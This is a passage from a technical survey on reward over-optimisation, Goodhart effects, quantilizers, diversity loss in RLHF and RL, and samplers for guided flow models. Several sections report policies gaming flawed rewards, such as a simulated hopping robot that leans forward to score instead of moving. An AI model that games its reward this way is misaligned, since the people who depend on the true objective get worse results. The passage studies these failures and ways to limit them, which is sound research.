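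In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes with this distance. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

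In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-N

R = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. In this formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

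The linear cost from earlier in this section gives the best-of-N curve exactly. The true cost falls by 2λ − λ²/2, and the KL divergence is λ²/2, so d = λ/√2 and the improvement is d(2√2 − d). The curve can therefore arise without a neural network or a loss of diversity. It appears whenever lowering the proxy at first lowers the true cost too, and guidance then carries the samples past the optimum.

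Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional error, which lowers α. Simple regressional error cannot make the gold reward fall, so they attribute the decline, and most of β, to extremal error. Larger proxy models had smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, as it did in the image experiments by Liang and colleagues.

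Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data. The paper used GPT-4's preferences between answers as the gold standard.

### How much optimisation the data can support

More recent work connects the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. They let K be the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

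σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

One term in the minimum arises because moving the mean of a Gaussian by σ√(2K) requires K nats. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain cannot exceed that from choosing the best of them. The best of 2M Gaussian draws is at most about σ√(2 ln(2M)) above the mean.

Increasing the KL divergence beyond roughly ln(pM) therefore brings no further true gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. If every answer is relevant, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

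The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts and measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach as M grew. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data did not clearly separate √(ln M) from ln M, which explained 99.0%, although √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.

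Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-N with exponential reweighting of the 8,192 answers, which closely approximates sampling from the tilted target. More accurate sampling can prevent the excess loss of diversity that earlier sections described, but it can't supply information missing from the reward model. The experiments used language models, so the constants may differ for images or physical fields.

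### When a KL limit fails to protect

In these Gaussian models, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Their construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, however rare such rewards were before. If the base model exceeds t with probability F(t), the KL divergence is approximately

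(c/t)·ln(c/(t·F(t)))

For a heavy tail, this tends to zero as t grows. Suppose F(t) = t^(−3) and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same increase requires only 0.0003 nats. For a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1, it would require at least 112 nats.

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the samples are no better than before, despite the much higher score. A diversity check would not detect the problem either, because at t = 1,000,000 only one sample in 100,000 comes from the extreme region, and the rest keep their original proportions.

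The tilted target does not exist for such a reward, because its normalising constant is infinite for every positive λ. This cannot happen with a squared error or a negative log-probability, because these costs are never below zero and the corresponding reward therefore has a maximum. The theorem matters for rewards without an upper limit, and clipping them removes the problem. But where extreme outcomes matter, as with gains and losses in trading, clipping creates a new proxy error.

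The theorem proves that harmful low-KL distributions exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two language reward models, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Their search for high-scoring token sequences raised the larger model's reward from 0.33 to only 2.24. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They did not test image rewards.

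Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that optimising the proxy will keep improving true quality if the error depends on that quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided it has no upper bound. They also give a counterexample in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. True quality V is N(0, 1), and the proxy has a large Gaussian error when V is between −1 and 1 but none otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre samples. The paper gives the limit of the average quality as 0, whereas a direct calculation gives 1. In either case, average quality stays bounded while the proxy score grows without limit.

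*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had reached a similar division between light and heavy tails, finding only a weak effect for Gaussian errors and a strong one for power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend that analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Let the goal and the error be jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among samples that exceed a high proxy threshold, the average goal grows in proportion to the threshold, at the rate

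(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The correlation between proxy and goal among these samples tends to zero, but the goal keeps rising, so they call this case benign. Their result assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps the rate positive. Without that assumption the rate can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a rate of −0.25, so higher scores mean worse samples even though every distribution is Gaussian. This could happen if the features that a reward model overrates reduce real quality. It may also help explain why the gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed.

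Dependence between the error and the goal can also reverse the usual effect of the tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors are most likely when the goal is low, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A user therefore cannot judge a proxy by the tail of its scores alone.

### Sampling from the best fraction

A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad proxy without assuming anything about tails. It ranks the base distribution by the proxy and samples at random from the best fraction q, keeping the base proportions within that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's original work on the method, gives the motivating example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

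The guarantee follows from the definition. No sample becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. If h(x) is any harm that is never negative, then

E_quantilizer[h] ≤ E_base[h]/q

If the base model produces a harmful sample once in 1,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 10. These bounds hold even if the proxy ranks every harmful sample at the top.

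Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because its density ratio N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N. The tilted target has one too if the cost has a minimum. In the earlier Gaussian example, with cost (x − 2)²/2 and λ = 9, no sample becomes more than about 19 times as probable as under the base. An optimiser that always returns the same point has no such limit when the data are continuous, since the base probability of any single point is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that this remains true if the optimiser also maximises a term for staying close to the base. The limit is a formal reason to sample instead of searching for the best output, even when the user wants only one.

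A quantilizer can also preserve variety. About half of an MNIST model's digits are even. If a classifier ranks every even digit above every odd one, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns the even digits in their original proportions, regardless of small differences in the classifier's confidence. With q = 0.01, those differences would again determine which digits remain.

The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and a small q weakens it. Selecting in several rounds weakens it further because the factors multiply. Six rounds that each keep the better half of the partial samples can make an outcome up to 64 times as probable. The method also cannot find a good sample that the base model almost never produces.

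A quantilizer may also do badly when the proxy misses large benefits as well as harms. Carey assumes that the unmeasured part of the reward is acceptable on average under the base distribution, but large benefits may hide serious harms in that average, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey shows that if the unmeasured part is bounded below but not above, either imitating the base distribution or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it is unbounded in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

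Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving forward without falling. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance than these agents. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents had to learn the selected behaviour from limited data. For pinball, even the better half of the demonstrations contained only 190 games.

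## The same loss of diversity in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the distribution a learner draws its actions or answers from. When training maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, the best policy is the same tilted target that exact guidance samples from. Language models and robot controllers can therefore lose diversity for some of the same reasons as guided flow samplers.

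### The shared target

Let p be the base policy, π the trained policy, r the reward and β the weight on the penalty. The objective is

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖p)

This is the objective from the first section, apart from its sign and scale, so maximising it minimises KL(π‖p_λ), where p_λ(x) = p(x)·e^(r(x)/β)/Z is the tilted target with λ = 1/β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

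*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. The paper distinguishes between a target that doesn't match what the user wants and training that approximates the target badly, either of which can reduce diversity.

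### Collapse at the exact optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues trace collapse to the target itself. When β is small, a slightly lower reward can eliminate an answer, but answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions as in the base model at any β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and code, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. If the base model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, that answer therefore stays 99 times as likely.

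Keeping that ratio is not a loss when measured against the tilted target, but GX-Chen and colleagues still count it as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward, and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

### How training overshoots the optimum

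GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They used penalties from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

The shape of the target cannot fully explain this result. The two rewards are equal, so every run had the same optimal ratio of 1s to 2s, whatever its penalty. Runs that settled on different answers cannot all have reached that optimum.

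The usual gradient can itself favour the more common answer. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, without a penalty. The logit of answer a then changes at the rate

π(a)·(r(a) − E[r])

When two answers are both correct, the more common one gains probability faster. If the policy starts with 30% on answer 1, 20% on answer 2 and 50% on wrong answers, answer 2 begins with 40% of the correct outputs. Its share falls to 17% by the time the error rate reaches 1%, and to 7% when it reaches 0.1%. The idealised natural-gradient updates from the fine-tuning section would keep it at 40%. A KL penalty would eventually restore that share, but its effect is weak at β = 0.001. Real networks share parameters between answers, so the exact numbers would differ, and random variation between batches also pushes the share up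 or down.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes the loss of diversity to the update rule. It proposes an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, so updates stop once the predictions of future reward are consistent.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, MARA, picks a reference answer z that is both good and common under the base model. It then replaces the reward of every other good answer y by

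r(z) + β·(ln p(z) − ln p(y))

Rare good answers therefore get a larger reward, which exactly cancels their low base probability and makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative prompts, the forward-KL version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model. The standard errors were about 0.25, so this test shows no clear loss of diversity from GRPO that MARA could repair.

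### The direction of the KL divergence

A common explanation for collapse is that policy training minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p_λ), which averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL, KL(p_λ‖π), averages over samples from the target. If the policy drops one of two equally likely modes, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats but the forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a method for aligning diffusion models, therefore describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering.

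GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting a model that is too simple, such as a single Gaussian for a target with two peaks. A flexible model can reduce either divergence to zero, and both are zero only at the target. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) also says that diffusion and flow policies may be flexible enough to reduce the difference, but still predicts that the choice of divergence will affect performance.

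*TMPO* also shows that if the forward KL is below δ, no outcome's probability differs from the target by more than √(δ/2). But the same inequality holds for the reverse KL, so it is not a reason to prefer either direction. The stronger argument against reverse KL is that a policy trained only on its own samples gets no information about a mode it has stopped producing.

The penalty that ties the policy to the base model also has a direction, and reversing it does change the optimum. With the penalty β·KL(p‖π), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is

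π(x) = β·p(x)/(Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both formulas to two equally common modes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

| β | Share of second mode, reverse penalty | Share of second mode, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² % | 0.5% |

The direction of the penalty does matter, because at small β the forward penalty keeps much more of the second mode than the reverse penalty does. It still keeps little of that mode at β = 0.001, and if the rewards are equal, both penalties preserve the base proportions. The forward penalty also keeps more bad outputs. If 90% of base outputs earn 0 and the rest earn 1, a forward penalty with β = 0.02 leaves 1.8% bad outputs, while a reverse penalty leaves practically none.

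In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual intuition can reverse when a model already has several modes. Forward KL may take probability from an old mode to cover a new target, while reverse KL can move a nearby mode to the target and leave the old one in place.

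### Measured losses in language models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and best-of-N selection. Reinforcement learning generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning, but its outputs were less varied.

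Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the stages in more detail. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks from each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The Think and Instruct model lines go through supervised tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in average semantic distance between outputs, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

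| Model line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the Think line came before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Its supervised data was about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two other models. The Instruct line started from the supervised Think model, was trained further on data from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that narrow training data cause much of the loss, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also had an extra round of training and learned to answer without written reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning in Think models, the models' answers became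 less accurate but hardly more varied.

RL-Zero looks much less harmful to diversity, but it also improved the model less. It solved 50–61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity sharply when it has more effect. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

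Some loss of diversity is intended, because training should remove wrong answers. The excess is the loss of variety among correct answers that earn equal rewards. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the fall in diversity remained when they compared only correct outputs. The share varied greatly between tasks. It was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one coding benchmark and less than 10% for another.

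Measures of word variety can miss this loss completely. On story prompts, one such measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning that the stories became more similar. In pairwise comparisons, however, a language-model judge chose Think's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Other work finds that most of the loss occurs during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Olmo results suggest that studies disagree because DPO has little diversity left to remove if supervised tuning has already narrowed the model's output.

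Preference data can also favour common answers directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which human annotators prefer familiar text to equally good but unusual text. Suppose this adds a·ln p(x) to the learned reward. The tilted target then becomes proportional to

p(x)^(1 + λa)·e^(λ·true reward)

The bias sharpens the base distribution even among equally good answers. With a = 0.1 and λ = 100, a 60:40 split between two such answers becomes 99:1. Here the sharpening comes from an error in the proxy, so a better optimiser would reproduce it more faithfully.

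Training without a reward can also reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted small GPT models to samples from a synthetic language whose diversity was known. Most of the models were less diverse than the language, but some of those trained on the least data were more diverse.

### Flow policies for control

In control, each sample is an action, such as a movement of a robot arm. A flow policy receives the current state s, draws starting noise and transforms it into an action a. Offline reinforcement learning trains such a policy from recorded actions without trying new ones. A learned function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward of each action. The desired policy is the recorded behaviour reweighted by Q:

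π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s)·e^(λQ(s, a))

For each state, this is a tilted target with −Q as the cost. *FlowQ* (Alles, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that offline datasets often combine data from several earlier policies, so they contain several distinct ways to act. If half the recordings steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a single Gaussian fitted to them is centred on the obstacle, whereas a flow policy can represent both routes.

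*Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) trains the flow towards this target with a weighted loss like the one in the fine-tuning section, weighting each recorded action in proportion to e^(λQ). The exact minimiser generates the tilted target without an extra network to learn the guidance. One pass over fixed data leaves λ unchanged, but the paper's control algorithm also refines the policy iteratively. If each round reweights actions from the current policy, the weights multiply across rounds and the effective λ grows.

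Even with the exact loss, a finite dataset can lose variety. If the Q values at a state are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the effective share of the data is e^(−λ²σ²). This is 37% when λσ = 1, but only 0.012% when λσ = 3. In the second case, a million recorded actions carry about as much information as 123 equally weighted ones. The few actions that dominate the loss may include no examples of a rare but valuable way to act.

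FlowQ avoids these uneven weights by shifting the training paths. For a recorded action a, it replaces the usual path by a Gaussian with mean

t·a + (1 − t)²·λ(t)·∇Q(t·a)

and standard deviation 1 − t, where λ(t) starts at zero and sets the strength of the guidance over time. The gradient is with respect to the action. The formula comes from a first-order approximation to Q, so the method needs no samples from the policy to train the flow.

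The shift vanishes at time 1 for every fixed schedule that Alles and colleagues test, so each path ends at its own endpoint a. An exactly trained flow would therefore generate the tilted target only if those endpoints already followed that distribution. They describe the result as an approximation. In their two-dimensional tests, the schedule affected how strongly samples gathered around the best-scoring point, and the effect was strongest when λ(t) was proportional to t²/(1 − t).

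Standard control benchmarks score a policy by its total reward. A policy that always steers left can score as well as one that sometimes steers left and sometimes right, so a high total reward does not show that a flow policy has kept the variety in its training data.

### When one way of doing a task is enough

Keeping only one method often does no harm. If the state contains all relevant information, and the environment and reward never change, some deterministic policy achieves the highest return. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the left loses nothing as long as the left side stays clear and its estimate of that route is correct. Keeping to one side may even be safer than switching halfway.

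The loss of diversity matters when the preferred method can fail. Suppose a robot has two grasps, and each fails on 10% of objects, independently of the other. If the robot can try both, it fails on 1% of objects, but if it has lost the second grasp, it fails on 10%, however often it repeats the first.

Taking the majority vote of 16 answers from a language model helps only if its errors differ between attempts. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. RL-Zero, whose correct answers were about twice as varied, gained 15 percentage points from voting, while a Think model run without written reasoning gained 7. On TruthfulQA, voting made all the models less accurate because their most common answer was often a misconception.

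A full distribution can be useful even when the user wants one output. Korbak and colleagues point out that it lets a model express uncertainty, and that the single most probable text is often poor. Methods that compare many candidate translations or solutions can choose a better one.

A collapsed policy is also a poor starting point for later training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance, and reduced only its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns fell. This is because the KL divergence between Gaussians depends on the reference variance. Moving the learner's mean by 0.5 adds 12.5 nats if the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 1,250 nats if it is 0.01. The learner can hardly improve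 on a reference that gives almost no probability to other actions.

### Where the parallel with guidance ends

Guidance at sampling time does not change the base model, so diversity lost in one run does not carry over to the next. In reinforcement learning, as in repeated reweighting, each update changes the policy that generates the next training data, so an answer that has become rare may not be sampled, and therefore not directly reinforced, even if its reward is high. In control tasks, the policy also determines which states the learner visits, so losing one route can remove every example of the states beyond it.

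Despite this feedback, a policy can regain diversity as long as it still sometimes produces the neglected answers. In the Think models, for example, the reinforcement learning stage slightly increased diversity. The feedback is also weaker in offline training, because the dataset does not shrink when the policy narrows.

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly compare two methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. DRaFT, which trains the model with reward gradients, and DAS, which searches during sampling, both reached an aesthetic score of 7.22. LPIPS diversity was 0.46 with DRaFT and 0.65 with DAS, the same as the original model's. The DAS images also scored higher on ImageReward, 1.07 against 0.19. The comparison covers one reward on one model, but it shows that training can reduce diversity much more than search for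 the same gain in score.

The paper's own method, DAV, searches for high-reward images, trains the model on them, and searches again from the updated model. Although the training uses a forward KL objective, diversity fell to 0.53 as the aesthetic score rose to 8.04. The objective trains the model to cover all the images found in a round, but it cannot restore those the search missed, and each new search starts from the narrower model.

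## Sampling the tilted target instead of minimising the cost

DAS, the search method that matched a fine-tuned model's aesthetic score without losing diversity, tries to sample from the tilted target instead of minimising the cost. A sampler that does this accurately avoids excess loss of diversity because it reproduces the target's spread as well as its low cost. Some samplers draw the starting noise from a new distribution and leave the flow unchanged, while others select among partly generated samples along the path.

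### The source-guidance theorem

As the first section mentioned, Wang and colleagues prove that the unchanged flow produces exactly the tilted target if the starting noise comes from the density

q0(x0) = p0(x0)·e^(−λJ(T(x0))) / Z

where p0 is the original noise density.

The proof is a change of variables. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of T at x0. The flow turns the original noise density into the base density p(x1) = p0(x0)/|det A|. Applied to q0, the same flow gives

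q0(x0)/|det A| = p0(x0)·e^(−λJ(x1)) / (Z·|det A|) = p(x1)·e^(−λJ(x1)) / Z

The last expression is p_λ(x1). The argument does not require Gaussian noise, straight paths or a cost with a gradient.

In practice, the velocity field and the noise sampler both have errors. Wang and colleagues bound their combined effect by

W(target, output) ≤ e^L·(W(q0, actual noise) + ε)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, ε is the largest error in the velocity, and L measures how sharply the learned velocity changes from point to point. The flow can amplify errors by up to 2.7 times if L = 1 and 148 times if L = 5.

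The bound is of little use when modes are well separated. In the two-value example, the velocity becomes infinitely steep at the boundary between the modes, so L is infinite. Shifting all the noise by 0.01 sends an extra 0.4% of samples to +1, which is a Wasserstein error of 0.13.

### Three ways to draw the noise

Importance sampling is the simplest method. It draws N ordinary noise vectors, runs the flow on each, and resamples them with probabilities proportional to w = e^(−λJ(T(x0))), which is equivalent to resampling the N finished samples. It needs no gradient and becomes exact as N grows.

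Its weakness is that a few samples can carry almost all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one sample has all the weight. In the Gaussian example, with base N(0, 1) and cost (x − 2)²/2, the ESS is about 44% of N for λ = 1 and 8% for λ = 9. If ten independent coordinates each had this cost, the ESS would be 0.03% of N for λ = 1 and about one part in 10¹¹ for λ = 9. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, relates the efficiency of importance sampling to the χ² divergence between the target and the distribution the samples are drawn from. For large N, ESS/N is 1/(1 + χ²).

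Langevin sampling copes better with many dimensions because it uses the gradient. It starts from the full objective for the noise,

U(x0) = −ln p0(x0) + λJ(T(x0))

and adds fresh Gaussian noise ξ to every gradient step:

x0 ← x0 − η∇U(x0) + √(2η)·ξ

Without the last term, this is noise optimisation with a Gaussian penalty, and every run in the Gaussian example ends at the same point. With it, the samples keep a spread. The gradient in that example is a·(x0 − m), where a = 1 + λ and m is the target mean. Each step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηa)² and adds 2η, so the variance settles at

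1/(a(1 − ηa/2))

The exact value is 1/a. The table shows the effect of the step size for λ = 9, where the exact variance is 0.1 and the samples start with mean 0.

| Step size η | Final variance | Steps until the mean is within 1% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1005 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.133 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 1 |

Large steps are fast but leave the samples too spread out, and the method diverges once η exceeds 0.2. The Metropolis-adjusted version removes the error by accepting or rejecting each step according to the target density.

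Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats x0 as the position of a particle on a landscape with height U. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum v, follows its motion for several short steps, and accepts the new position with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in U + ‖v‖²/2. Exact motion would keep this total constant, so the acceptance step only corrects the error from using finite steps. The particle can travel far in one iteration, which helps it explore. The method provably converges if U has a single bowl-shaped minimum and is smooth enough, but the flow map usually breaks this condition.

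The acceptance step matters in the two-value example because the cost gradient is zero almost everywhere. Plain Langevin sampling uses the cost only through its gradient, so it leaves half the samples at each value. The Metropolis-adjusted and Hamiltonian versions compare the cost before and after each move, so with enough steps they put the correct 73% of samples at +1 for λ = 1. Importance sampling also gives the correct share because it doesn't use the gradient.

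### Accuracy in low dimensions

Wang and colleagues compared these samplers on two-dimensional problems, running the Langevin and Hamiltonian methods for 100 iterations. Importance sampling gave accurate, varied samples on every problem, and its error kept falling as N grew. The Metropolis-adjusted and Hamiltonian methods also did well when the flow started from a circle or a uniform distribution.

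On the flow from eight Gaussian clusters to two crescent moons, most of the Langevin-based methods sampled the target poorly because each chain (the sequence of noise points that one run visits) tended to stay near the local minimum where it started. The number of chains in each region therefore depended on the starting noise instead of the target. Importance sampling avoided this because its draws were independent and covered all the clusters, but that advantage depends on the problem having only two dimensions.

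A harder test was the physical model in which noise optimisation had narrowed a parameter that the cost ignored. The model describes a quantity x that decays while a periodic force drives it:

dx/dt = −a·x + b·sin(ωt)

The flow generates the three parameters a, b and ω together with 100 points of the resulting trajectory. The cost is 20 times the squared distance of a and b from chosen values. Away from the edges of the permitted range, a and b therefore each have a standard deviation of 0.16 under the target, down from 0.58 in the base distribution, while ω should stay uniform.

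Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with each method and compared the parameters with a reference distribution. Hamiltonian sampling matched it best, reproducing the spread of the two conditioned parameters and covering the range of ω. Noise optimisation ran for about as long and usually converged early, so a lack of computation does not explain its collapse. This is the clearest evidence that sampling the noise can prevent excess loss of diversity, although the problem has only 103 dimensions and the target has no widely separated modes.

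### Running costs and larger problems

Every gradient step on the noise requires backpropagation through the whole flow, and Wang and colleagues call this a main limitation. Their Hamiltonian runs on the three-parameter model used 200 iterations of 50 steps each, or about 10,000 gradients per chain. On MNIST, plain Langevin sampling took 218 seconds for a batch of 16 digits, about 14 seconds per digit.

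To reduce computation, they train the flow on pairs of noise and data matched by optimal transport, so that paths are nearly straight and two solver steps are enough. Computing this matching exactly is too slow for large datasets, and the usual approximation from small batches can introduce bias.

Sampling can still take less time than optimisation when the user wants many samples, because one chain yields many while each optimisation yields one. Parikh and colleagues reconstructed chaotic waves on a 256×256 grid from partial observations. Because D-Flow was much slower than their Langevin method, they drew only 20 samples with it, compared with 100 with theirs, and left it out of a later turbulence test. However, successive states of a chain are similar, so in the Gaussian example with η = 0.01, 100 of them contain about as much information about the mean as five independent samples.

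Parikh and colleagues run several chains and can start them from partly optimised noise, so that different chains begin in different modes. This helps find the modes, but does not sample them in the right proportions unless the chains also move between them.

When the wave observations contained 10% noise, samples from gradient guidance violated the governing equation far more than samples from the Langevin method, which had the lowest violations in every setting. These low violations show that the Langevin samples were physically plausible, but they don't establish that the spread was correct. On the two-dimensional tests with a broad target, where a reference was available, gradient guidance had Wasserstein errors of 0.56 to 0.63, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the Langevin method.

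The variance formula may explain why the Langevin method did worse than D-Flow on precise observations. When an observation is precise, *a* is large, so the same step size inflates the variance more.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and weight collapse

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does not wait for finished samples. It starts with K particles, and each round has three steps:

1. Move every particle a short way along the path, adding some noise.
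2. Predict each particle's endpoint and compute a weight from its cost.
3. Draw K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

If the model's own noisy sampler moves the particles, the weight for one round is

e^(−λ(J(new predicted endpoint) − J(old predicted endpoint)))

The product of these factors along the path, multiplied by an initial weight based on the first prediction, is e^(−λJ(x1)), because the intermediate costs cancel. With enough particles, SMC can therefore reach the tilted target even if the early predictions are poor.

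Poor predictions are harmful when there are few particles. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that predicted endpoints were close to random at high noise levels, even for a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Selection at that stage removes particles almost arbitrarily. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a similar problem in language-model reasoning, where early scores are overconfident and a few particles quickly receive nearly all the weight.

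An example with four images shows how this happens. Suppose their predicted rewards are 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, and λ = 10, as in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment at the start. If the weights depend only on these rewards, the best image has 93% of the weight and the ESS is 1.14. Standard resampling then produces four copies of that image 76% of the time.

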